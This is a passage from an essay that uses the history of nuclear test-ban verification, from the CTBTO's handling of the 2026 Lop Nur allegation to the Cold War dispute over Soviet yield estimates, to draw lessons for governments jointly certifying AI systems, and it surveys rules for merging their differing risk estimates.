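The next attempt to build a joint system gave scientists a narrower task. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both blocs and from neutral countries such as Sweden, which had proposed the group. The experts worked out how countries could exchange seismic records and process them in a common way, but governments would decide whether the result was good enough to verify a ban. The group also tested its designs in worldwide trials, the last of which was due to start in 1995 with a planned 20 or so arrays of seismometers and about 30 single stations. Richards and Zavales expected this sparse network to detect considerably smaller events than people in 1960 had thought possible with the much denser Geneva system.

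The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 kept this division of labour. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs the International Monitoring System, which has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. They detect waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The organisation's data centre first compiles a list of events automatically. Analysts then review the list and issue a bulletin with the time, place and magnitude of each event that meets the centre's definition. Under the treaty's protocol, member states make the final judgement on what an event was. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) notes that the protocol also doesn't provide for the centre to estimate an explosion's yield.

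The centre still needs a shared model of the Earth to locate a signal's source. Waves travel faster through some rock than through others, and an error of one second can move the estimated source by several kilometres. The centre therefore applies corrections for particular stations and regions. Scientists calibrate these with events whose time and place they know, such as mine blasts and old nuclear tests. National experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, then examine the proposed corrections in Working Group B, a verification committee that is open to every signatory and normally works by consensus.

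The same committee reviews the screening criteria, within limits set by the treaty. The protocol lists the features that the criteria may use, including an event's depth, the relative strength of different waves and the old criterion of first motion. The centre uses the criteria only to screen out events that look natural or non-nuclear, and never declares that an event was a nuclear test. Any state can also ask the centre to apply that state's own criteria to the shared bulletin. Two governments can therefore use the same data and list of events but apply different standards for judging which events are suspicious, and so avoid the arguments that caused the 1959 talks to fail.

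One weakness is that the treaty has not entered into force. 178 states have ratified it, but nine of the 44 whose ratification it requires have not, including China, Russia and the United States (CTBTO, 2026). Until all nine do, no state can demand an on-site inspection. The other weakness is that the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network can identify them only down to about 500 tons of TNT, so the specification is stricter than the shared model can check.

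### The Lop Nur dispute

An American allegation in 2026 fell into this gap. On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. Eleven days later, his colleague Christopher Yeaw presented the evidence, a magnitude 2.75 signal from the area of Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, recorded by a monitoring station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion".

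On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. On 17 February it added that the network had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below 500 tons, and the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence. The two statements are compatible, but nobody could have inferred the events from the first one, and Osugi finds it unclear why the organisation waited to report them.

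NORSAR, an independent Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. It estimated the event's size at 3 to 15 tons. It found that the balance of wave types could fit an explosion, but that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in recordings from only one good station. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) quotes Christopher Wright, an independent analyst, who thought a chemical explosion of a few tons could have produced the signal.

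SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German foreign-policy institute, takes the allegation more seriously, while conceding that the evidence is inconclusive. It argues that the second signal was the cavity collapsing after the explosion. It also multiplies the American estimate of 10 tons by a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, which gives 200 to 400 tons, too much for a permitted experiment. Neither step is convincing. A cavity should collapse at the site of its explosion, but the locations that the CTBTO published for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, although with so little data they may be badly wrong. The larger yield assumes that there was a cavity, so it can't be evidence for one. Once the model includes decoupling, a faint signal is compatible with either a small event or a large, hidden one.

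China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced a return to testing the previous October. China has not offered a detailed alternative explanation, but Paul Richards, the seismologist who co-wrote the history of the Geneva talks, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have records from closer stations that could settle the matter. China keeps most of that network closed to outsiders.

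Both governments have since worked on the problem, mostly apart from the shared system. In September the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks between them on China's arsenal and its compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) describes how, a few days later, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test. That should improve the American model of decoupling, but China has no more reason to accept it than the Soviets had to accept Hardtack. The CTBTO practised on-site inspections in Namibia in November with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries (Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026), but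 it can't yet carry one out at Lop Nur.

The lesson for an AI safety proof is that parties should settle how to revise a world model before anyone has new data, including who may collect the data and with what instruments. The Geneva experts left this open, and the first revision broke their agreement. Seismologists eventually found the right numbers by checking their model against underground nuclear explosions, of which governments set off more than 1,500 in the three decades after the talks failed, but nobody can calibrate a model of AI catastrophes against repeated real events.

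## The disputed formula for measuring Soviet nuclear tests, 1974 to 1990

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. From 1981 until 1990 the American government repeatedly said that the Soviet Union had probably violated it. The accusation depended largely on one parameter in a seismic model, a correction for the difference between the rock under Nevada and the rock under Kazakhstan. The largest Soviet tests were more than twice the limit according to the correction that the American government adopted in 1977, but close to the limit according to the one that most of the evidence supported.

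### How the limit came to be 150 kilotons

Neither government based the 150-kiloton limit on what seismologists could measure. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow for the summit. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 before the Soviets could reply, because he had heard overnight that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least that much. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits.

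Van der Vink and Paine think negotiators chose the 150-kiloton limit because it interfered least with American weapons development. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage. The United States could no longer set off large explosions in Nevada because earlier ones had caused damage in Las Vegas. The Soviets had an Arctic island, Novaya Zemlya, where they were thought to have tested up to three megatons.

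William Hyland, who had worked for Kissinger, gave a Soviet diplomat a different account ten years later. He said the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, and Kissinger then decided that even this was too high. The two American accounts differ on whether Kissinger raised the number to satisfy the Pentagon or lowered it against the military's wishes. The Soviet ministries that built and used the weapons wanted a sliding scale, with one or two tests above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down to smaller yields. Soviet negotiators dropped the idea partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

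The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit records that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted 150 kilotons as "a big concession on our part". He also wanted to put aside "all second-rate matters, details about water and sand". Kissinger had already accepted a less detailed Soviet text on the exchange of geological information, and the later dispute was about this kind of detail.

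Both governments recognised that designers can't predict a bomb's yield precisely. They therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the size of the wave in its first few seconds, take the logarithm, adjust for distance and average the results from many stations to get the magnitude, $m$. An increase of one unit means a wave ten times as large.

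To convert magnitude into yield, they need a formula based on explosions whose yield they already know, and the Americans had most of theirs in Nevada. The government kept its own formula secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, fitted one to published data. For large explosions, with the yield $Y$ in kilotons, it is

$$\log_{10} Y = 1.25\,m - 4.95$$

This formula overestimates explosions in Kazakhstan, where the Soviets had their main test site. Nevada lies in a geologically young region with very hot rock deep below the surface, which absorbs much of a P wave's energy. Kazakhstan's rock is old, cold and solid, so the waves lose less on their way out. The same bomb therefore has a higher magnitude there, and seismologists have to subtract a correction, $b$, before they use the Nevada formula:

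$$\log_{10} Y = 1.25\,(m - b) - 4.95$$

The largest Soviet tests under the treaty reached a magnitude of about 6.2, which gives the following yields:

| Correction | Basis | Yield in kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kazakhstan treated as if it were Nevada | 630 |
| 0.2 | American government's choice in 1977 | 355 |
| 0.35 | Frequencies of the P waves | 230 |
| 0.45 | Surface waves and P-wave travel times | 173 |

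Each extra 0.1 lowers the yield by a quarter. A correction of 0.5 would put the test at exactly 150 kilotons.

American seismologists had encountered this problem before the treaty existed. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons, almost four times the true figure. With the slope in Evernden and Marsh's formula, that error corresponds to a correction of 0.46, almost the same as the best later estimate for Kazakhstan. The match is partly luck, since the two sites are thousands of kilometres apart.

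In June 1974 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (1974) had suggested setting the limit at magnitude 5.8 instead of in kilotons, to avoid having to convert magnitude to yield. They also insisted that any limit apply equally to both countries. But magnitude 5.8 corresponds to about 200 kilotons in Nevada and, with a correction of 0.45, only about 55 kilotons in Kazakhstan. The limit of magnitude 4.75 that the two sides had discussed in 1960 had the same hidden inequality.

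### How seismologists estimated the correction

Seismologists made one estimate from the mix of frequencies in a P wave. They compared the frequencies that arrived at a distant station with those an explosion should emit, and worked out how much the rock in between had absorbed. This method reportedly gave 0.35 for Kazakhstan. Evernden and Marsh thought the estimate could be off by as much as 0.1 because the method required assumptions about the original wave.

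Another method estimated yield from Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and largely avoid the hot rock, so it didn't need the correction. For 33 Soviet explosions, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as large as the Rayleigh wave method did. Evernden and Marsh found that corrections of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya and 0.45 for Kazakhstan would make the two methods agree.

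The travel times of P waves provided another estimate. Hot rock both slows and weakens these waves, so a wave's delay indicates how much energy it has lost. Soviet bulletins had published arrival times for decades, including those at Semipalatinsk, near the Kazakh test site. These times again gave 0.45, with an error of only about 0.02. The most precise value for the disputed parameter therefore came partly from the Soviets' own published data.

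Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used Rayleigh waves to calibrate the P-wave formula directly for Kazakhstan. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons. The similar yields suggest that the Soviets were observing some limit, but identifying that limit as 150 kilotons depends on the calibration.

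Some evidence from outside seismology supported the larger correction of 0.35. American intelligence believed that the Soviet warheads introduced between 1973 and 1976 had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. Applying a correction of 0.2 to five large tests at Novaya Zemlya gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead, while 0.35 gave 400 to 500 kilotons. This argument assumes that the Soviets tested the warheads at full yield, but it suggests that two parts of the American government were using incompatible numbers.

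The evidence did not fully clear the Soviets. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the five largest tests in Kazakhstan averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected further seismological details to explain the excess, and argued that testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150 would give the Soviets no technical advantage. Both points are plausible, but the first was a prediction, and Evernden had been arguing for a large correction since 1971.

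### The conservative choice of 1977

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors nuclear tests reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The American government complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaints. By early 1985 the United States had sent 13 inquiries about possible breaches, and the Soviet Union had sent eight about American tests.

In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the value that the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine explain that the panel wanted to be "conservative", meaning fairly sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh write instead that the government chose 0.2 by "bureaucratic fiat" and never explained why, at a time when the evidence for Kazakhstan already supported at least 0.40.

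The panel had a reasonable case. A government that misses a real violation may fall behind its rival in weapons, while a false alarm leads only to a diplomatic quarrel. Conservative assumptions are usually good in engineering too, where the builder uses some extra steel to be safe.

If the true correction was 0.45, an American analyst who used 0.2 would estimate a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons at 308 kilotons. To appear legal, the Soviets would have had to stay below about 73 kilotons. The panel's choice in effect halved the limit for the Soviet Union without any negotiation. This might have done little harm if everyone had remembered that the estimates were deliberately high, but officials and commentators treated them as the most likely values.

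It also made later improvements look suspicious. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the government raised the correction several times over the following decade, as the evidence improved. Each increase lowered the estimated size of the Soviet tests, which looked to sceptics like a favour to Moscow. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, claims that the Carter White House ordered the 1977 change and that it cut the estimates in half (a correction of 0.2 lowers them by 44 percent). It warns that if the United States also excused the tests it now put at 300 kilotons, the Soviets would move on to tests of 600.

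### The case that the Soviets were cheating

The Heritage Foundation's best argument works with any correction. The foundation compared Soviet tests with earlier ones at the same site, whose waves had passed through much the same rock. The tests after 1978 were about twice as powerful as those from 1976 to 1978. If the earlier tests were at the treaty limit, the later ones were at about 300 kilotons. If the later ones were legal, the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which the foundation found hard to believe. The change is even harder to explain in Evernden and Marsh's data, where the highest magnitude rose from 5.8 to 6.2, which means a threefold increase in yield.

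The Heritage Foundation counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially above the limit. It thought the Soviets had a motive to exceed it because they were introducing new missiles with large warheads. It also thought they had little to fear because the United States had let earlier breaches of other treaties pass. President Reagan was more cautious in his reports to Congress, but he too concluded that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

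The Office of Technology Assessment offered two innocent explanations for the jump. Testing in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the limit took effect, so the low yields of 1976 to 1978 may not have been a response to the treaty. The Soviets may also have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Neither explanation is proven. The Soviets' 1987 offer to let Americans calibrate the Kazakh site is stronger evidence against cheating. Calibration would have produced a better formula that also applied to old recordings, so a government that had been cheating for a decade would have risked exposure. The Heritage Foundation did not have this evidence when it was writing in 1984, because Moscow was still refusing on-site measurement.

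The Office also published yields that Lynn Sykes and others had calculated for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan. With a correction of 0.35, the yields calculated from P waves ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Including surface waves lowered the average to 150. With the same correction, Evernden and Marsh's formula gives 230 kilotons for magnitude 6.2, so Sykes's group must have used different magnitudes or a different formula. Two governments could therefore agree on a correction and still disagree about who was cheating if they didn't agree on the rest of the model.

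The most useful check was to apply the same method to American tests. With a correction below 0.35, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, as did about the same number of American tests. This is expected with any imperfect method if both countries test up to the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear slightly larger. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, studied the whole distribution of estimates and concluded that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

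### How uncertainty became room to cheat

Officials told Congress that seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty. This means 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half between 118 and 190. In early 1987 Robert Barker of the Defense Department told two Senate committees that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300, "with 95 percent probability". A senator could easily have understood this to mean that the Soviets could almost certainly conduct a 300-kiloton test without being caught.

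The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be within the 150-kiloton limit. The chance that every such test would appear to comply was about 1 in 1,600 for two tests and about 1 in 64,000 for three. Random error could also expose cheating, since a 300-kiloton test was as likely to look like a 600-kiloton test as a 150-kiloton one.

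The calculation for repeated tests assumes that the errors are independent. But an error in the site correction shifts every estimate from that site in the same direction, and much of the uncertainty in the American estimates came from such errors. The actual error made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The Office acknowledged that a country could exploit an error in the site correction to cheat, but only if it knew that the error made its explosions look smaller.

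Seismologists could also have reduced the random part of the uncertainty by combining several types of wave. If $Z$ independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of $K$, the combined factor is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

Combining two independent methods of estimating a test's yield, each with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The U.S. government had not formally adopted the combined method, so officials continued to quote a factor of 2.

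The accuracy required for an acceptable treaty also changed. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered a factor of 2 good enough, because the Soviets could not test repeatedly above the limit without being noticed, and a single undetected test would gain them little. By the late 1980s the required factor was 1.3, the same accuracy that the U.S. government claimed for its own new method.

In June 1988 William Burns, the head of the American arms control agency, told Congress that the aim was to verify beyond reasonable doubt that the Soviets were complying. The United States could not yet do so, he said, and "that is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This reasoning was mistaken, because the limits of American seismology were not evidence about what the Soviets had done.

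### Calibration only after ratification

The treaty's protocol, in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, offered a remedy by requiring each side to hand over the yield, date, time, depth and coordinates of two tests from each geologically distinct testing area. Their yields had to be as close to the limit as possible and at least a tenth of it. The Ford Library Museum's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper, presents this as the first time the two countries would share data on their weapon tests.

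The two governments were to exchange the data only when the treaty was ratified. President Carter didn't pursue ratification because he wanted a complete test ban instead. In the 1980s senators hesitated because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, but the data that might have reassured them could be exchanged only after they consented to the treaty. The governments finally exchanged the data in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

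The Heritage Foundation objected that the data would have been worthless, because the Soviets could have reported false yields for the two tests and so made all their other tests look smaller. This was a fair criticism. The Office of Technology Assessment, which disagreed with Heritage about most things, also pointed out that the protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's numbers.

### A cable near the bomb

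The Reagan administration wanted to measure each large test at the test site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. Instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. This gives the speed of the shock wave, which is higher for a bigger bomb.

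The administration called this a direct measurement. In fact CORRTEX, like seismology, infers the yield from the motion of the rock, and it depends on an empirical formula based mainly on American tests. It has several sources of error:

- **Position.** Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.
- **The canister.** If the bomb sits at one end of its container, energy flows towards the other end, which can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The materials inside can add an error of 20 to 30 percent.
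- **The choice of data.** For an American explosion of 62 kilotons in granite, estimates from a 4.5-millisecond stretch of the recording ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. A stretch of 3.7 milliseconds gave an average of 60. Analysts knew which stretch to use because they had experience with similar tests.

The administration predicted from four experiments in Nevada that CORRTEX would have an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons, provided the rock was of a kind that Americans had tested in. In public, officials often left out the condition about rock. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate once the site was calibrated. It suggested using CORRTEX for the calibration, after which the parties would no longer need it.

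CORRTEX also can't detect a secret test, because technicians have to know in advance where to drill. Van der Vink and Paine argue that this was part of its appeal to officials who opposed a complete ban, since working on CORRTEX took time away from the seismology that such a ban would need. They are not neutral, as Van der Vink had directed the Office's study and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But they quote Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a test ban and wrote in 1988 that people in the government who wanted to slow progress towards one regarded the method's limitations as "virtues".

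### The joint experiment and ratification

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions. At the American test, in Nevada, the American method, CORRTEX, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, according to the Washington Post. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, measuring from far away, had found a yield of 140 kilotons, which was what the Americans had planned. The CORRTEX estimate was above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons, so the test was a likely violation by the standard Washington had been applying to Moscow.

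The State Department announced that the test was within the limit, and it was entitled to. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a measurement of 163 kilotons is compatible with any yield from about 125 to 212. The Office of Technology Assessment had compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police don't stop a driver whom the radar clocks at 58.7. It thought an estimate would have to reach 180 or 190 kilotons before anyone could conclude that a violation was likely. (Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet side of the experiment, said in 2005 that the American explosion had in fact been 180 kilotons.)

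Other data supported this conclusion. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions in Kazakhstan. A Norwegian station had recorded four of the more recent ones. The signals were weak at that distance, but the yields estimated from them matched the published figures to within a factor of 1.3. The Soviets had also given the Americans yields for five earlier tests as part of the ratification process. Moscow had agreed to their release, but Washington refused, so independent seismologists could not use them.

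The two governments never negotiated a common value for the correction, but in June 1990 they signed a new protocol that made the correction much less important. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) summarises the protocol's terms. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could use seismic monitoring and measure the shock wave on site. For any test planned above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors. The monitoring side would also receive rock samples, which addressed Brezhnev's point about water and sand.

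Politics had also changed as the Cold War was ending. A Soviet official told Paine that Moscow had gone along with CORRTEX so as "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, from which it wanted agreements on larger matters. Less was now at stake, because more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads. In February 1990 the American report on Soviet compliance dropped the charge of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence had suggested some tests were over the limit. The Senate consented unanimously in September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

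Two governments that certify AI systems to each other could easily repeat the mistake of 1977. In the DNA-screening example, a cautious government might assume that the world model errs once in 1,000 orders when its best estimate is once in 10,000. That would raise the bound for its rival's system from about 10 percent to 63 percent, and a system that met the agreed limit would fail. The governments would do better to put the best estimate in the model and negotiate any safety margin openly as part of the limit, as the Americans and Soviets did when they agreed to overlook slight breaches. But a government accused of running a dangerous AI system couldn't answer the accusation as the Soviets did. They knew the yields of their own bombs, so they could invite the Americans to measure one with a fair idea of what they would find. The accused government wouldn't know the true probability of harm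 either.

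## Two governments with different probabilities: ways to merge their models

The Americans and Soviets never agreed on a value for the seismic correction. Two governments in that position can keep arguing or adopt a rule for combining their estimates. Statisticians and economists have studied such rules for decades. Different rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI system, and each rule gives a government some reason to misreport what it believes.

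In a hypothetical case, governments A and B have agreed on a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year (0.0001) for the probability that an AI system causes serious harm. A's experts put the probability between 0.00002 and 0.00008, and B's experts put it between 0.00005 and 0.0005. Based on their own estimates, A would approve the system and B would not.

Each range is a simple credal set, the set of distributions that a proof has to cover. Credal sets are normally convex, which means that a set containing two distributions also contains every weighted average of them. Here a year has only two possible outcomes, harm or no harm, so the probability of harm determines the distribution, and the credal set is a range of probabilities. The bound is the highest probability in that range.

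### Four ways to merge the numbers

| Rule | Merged figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection (only what both governments consider possible) | 0.00005 to 0.00008 | Passes |
| Convex hull (the smallest convex set containing both ranges) | 0.00002 to 0.0005 | Fails |
| Arithmetic average of the upper values | 0.00029 | Fails |
| Geometric average of the upper values | about 0.0002 | Fails |

The intersection of the two governments' ranges contains the true probability if both ranges do. But if B is right that the probability may be 0.0005, the intersection leaves out the possibility that ought to worry everyone. The more optimistic government always sets the upper bound, so a government that wants approval only has to lower the top of its range.

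A government that wants to block the system can raise the bottom of its range instead. If B claimed that the probability was at least 0.0001, the intersection of the two ranges would be empty. Under a carelessly written treaty, every system, however dangerous, would then pass, because an empty set contains no distribution for which the specification could fail.

The convex hull lets each government keep every possibility it takes seriously. When only one probability is at stake, a system passes only if it passes both governments' own tests. The weakness is that a government can veto a system by being too pessimistic. If B reported 0.05 instead of 0.0005, no number A reported would make any difference. The pessimism need not be dishonest. The American panel that chose too small a seismic correction in 1977 was trying to be careful, but its error hurt the Soviets.

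The arithmetic average, which statisticians call linear pooling, treats the two governments as equally credible. It halves the effect of an exaggeration, but that helps little when the limit is so low. If A reports 0.00008, B can block the system by reporting anything above 0.00012. If B reports more than 0.0002, the average exceeds the limit even if A reports zero.

To get the geometric average, the governments multiply their two figures and take the square root. (Strictly, they should do this with the odds, but at such low probabilities the difference is negligible.) The main argument for this method is that it gives the same result whether the governments average before or after they take new evidence into account. Suppose A gives some event a 10 percent chance and B gives it 90 percent, and they then find evidence that is nine times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't.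 If they take the arithmetic average first, they start at 50 percent and the evidence moves them to 90. If they take the evidence into account first, A moves to 50 percent and B to 99, and the arithmetic average is only 74. The geometric average of the odds gives 90 percent in either order.

Unfortunately, the geometric average is very sensitive to low numbers. If A reports anything below about 0.00002, the bottom of its own range, the system passes even though B reports 0.0005. If A reports zero, the average is zero whatever B reports, so a government can force approval by reporting an extremely low probability.

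A median would limit the damage from extreme reports if there were many parties, but with only two it is the same as the arithmetic average. The governments could add a third estimate from a neutral expert. If it lay between theirs, it would be the median, and neither government could change the result by exaggerating further. The governments would have to agree on the expert, whose estimate would then decide the matter.

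The convex hull is probably the most realistic of these rules, because it lets either government reject a system, which sovereign governments can do anyway. Unless B gets something in return, it is unlikely to accept a system that it considers five times too dangerous just because the system passes under an average of the two governments' probabilities.

### The same number for different reasons

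The governments can also agree on the number and still have a problem. Suppose the system causes harm only if two independent safeguards fail in the same year: a filter that blocks dangerous outputs and an alarm that shuts the system down. The governments give them these probabilities of failure:

| | Filter fails | Alarm fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government A | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
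| Government B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Average of each part | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.00255 |

Both governments estimate the probability of harm at 0.0001, exactly the limit, so both approve. But if they average their figures for each safeguard before multiplying, the result is about 25 times the limit. Averaging their complete models instead keeps the probability at 0.0001, but the safeguards are no longer independent. Each fails about 5 percent of the time, yet they almost never fail together, a relationship neither government believes exists. Geometric averages would give a failure probability of about 0.01 for each safeguard and roughly 0.0001 for both failing together, but would hide the governments' disagreement.

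*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it, while others love it and expect the bridge to leave it unchanged. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

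*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each puts his own chance at 85 percent or more, so they can't both be right. If their chances are in fact equal, each should expect −2. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives an example closer to this subject, in which people agree to go to war because both sides are confident.

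Economists have proposed tests to filter out such agreements. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would give weight to unanimity only when the parties agree on the probabilities of the outcomes involved. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, require that a single set of beliefs could justify the choice for every party. Both tests rule out the duel. But the agreement about the two safeguards passes the first test because the governments agree on the probability of harm, and the second because A's beliefs would also justify approval for B. The tests catch cases where a disagreement about values offsets a disagreement about beliefs, whereas in this case two disagreements about beliefs offset each other.

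Whether the 0.0001 that both governments agreed on is too high or too low depends on why they disagree about the alarm and the filter. Suppose A's engineers have found a real flaw in the alarm, B's engineers have found one in the filter, and neither side has told the other. Then both high figures are correct, and the probability of harm is 0.1 times 0.1, or 1 in 100, which is 100 times the agreed number. If the low figures are better informed, the probability is 1 in a million, which is one hundredth of the agreed number.

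*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses this kind of agreement, which Mongin and Pivato have named "complementary ignorance". The parties agree on a probability only because each has different private information. In Mongin's example, two people draw from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, say one white ball in ten. Each draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back without showing the other. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. A person who drew white will say 10 percent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. If both say 10 percent, every kind of average gives 10 percent, but an observer can work out that both drew white and the number is certainly even.

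The problem disappears if the two people tell each other their answers, because each can then work out what the other has seen. Governments would also do better to compare their figures for every part of the world model before merging any totals. In the safeguards case, a table of four numbers would be enough to show that something was wrong.

### Merging beliefs and values together

The world model contains the parties' beliefs, and the specification contains their values. It seems sensible to let one committee merge the beliefs and another merge the values. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, proved that this can't work in general. They set four conditions:

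- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group adopts it.
- The group never chooses one option when every member prefers another.

The only way to merge beliefs that always meets these conditions is to adopt the beliefs of a single member, a dictator. In a related 1989 result, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish showed that if two people differ in both probabilities and values, no true compromise between them can follow the usual rules of rational choice and also respect every preference they share.

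In the duel example, a group that averages the two men's beliefs and values will forbid a duel that both men want. Similarly, two committees could each do a fair job and still produce documents that together ban an AI system both governments would like to use.

One reply is to drop the last condition in cases where beliefs differ. Gilboa and colleagues prove that if society has to respect only agreements based on shared probabilities, it must use a weighted average of its members' probabilities and a weighted average of their values. This is the best theoretical argument for the arithmetic average. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, and one member could even get all the weight, so A and B would still have to negotiate how much weight to give each model.

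Another reply is that the group doesn't need a single distribution. Danan and co-authors (2016) let society and each of its members hold a credal set. A member firmly prefers one option to another only if the first is better under every distribution in that member's set. Roughly, society can respect all such firm preferences without a dictator only if its members' sets intersect, and its own set must then lie within the intersection. If society has to respect them only where members also share the same values, its set can lie anywhere in the convex hull of the members' sets. These results give the intersection and the hull some theoretical support, but they don't settle which of the two A and B should use.

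Shared credal sets don't eliminate spurious unanimity either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out that people with the same set of probability distributions can still rely on different members of it. For example, two governments might both refuse to say that deploying a system is at least as good as waiting. One relies on the most pessimistic distribution because it fears an accident, while the other relies on the most optimistic one because it fears that a working system would make its rival rich. They both withhold judgement, but they don't agree on anything that could guide a decision.

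Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) try to avoid choosing between the parties' beliefs by condemning an outcome only if it is worse under every weighted average of those beliefs. The duel fails this test if we add up the two men's values, because the winner's 1 and the loser's −5 make −4 whoever wins. The test is inconclusive for the invented AI system, which passes on A's figures and fails on B's upper value. The test can therefore rule out some bad agreements, but it can't replace an agreement on the model.

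### Giving more weight to the better forecaster

The governments could also keep their models separate and let later events show which is more accurate. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations, either allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system together. They have different beliefs and values, and each knows what the other believes. A policy for the system is efficient if no other policy would be better for both nations, with each judging by its own beliefs.

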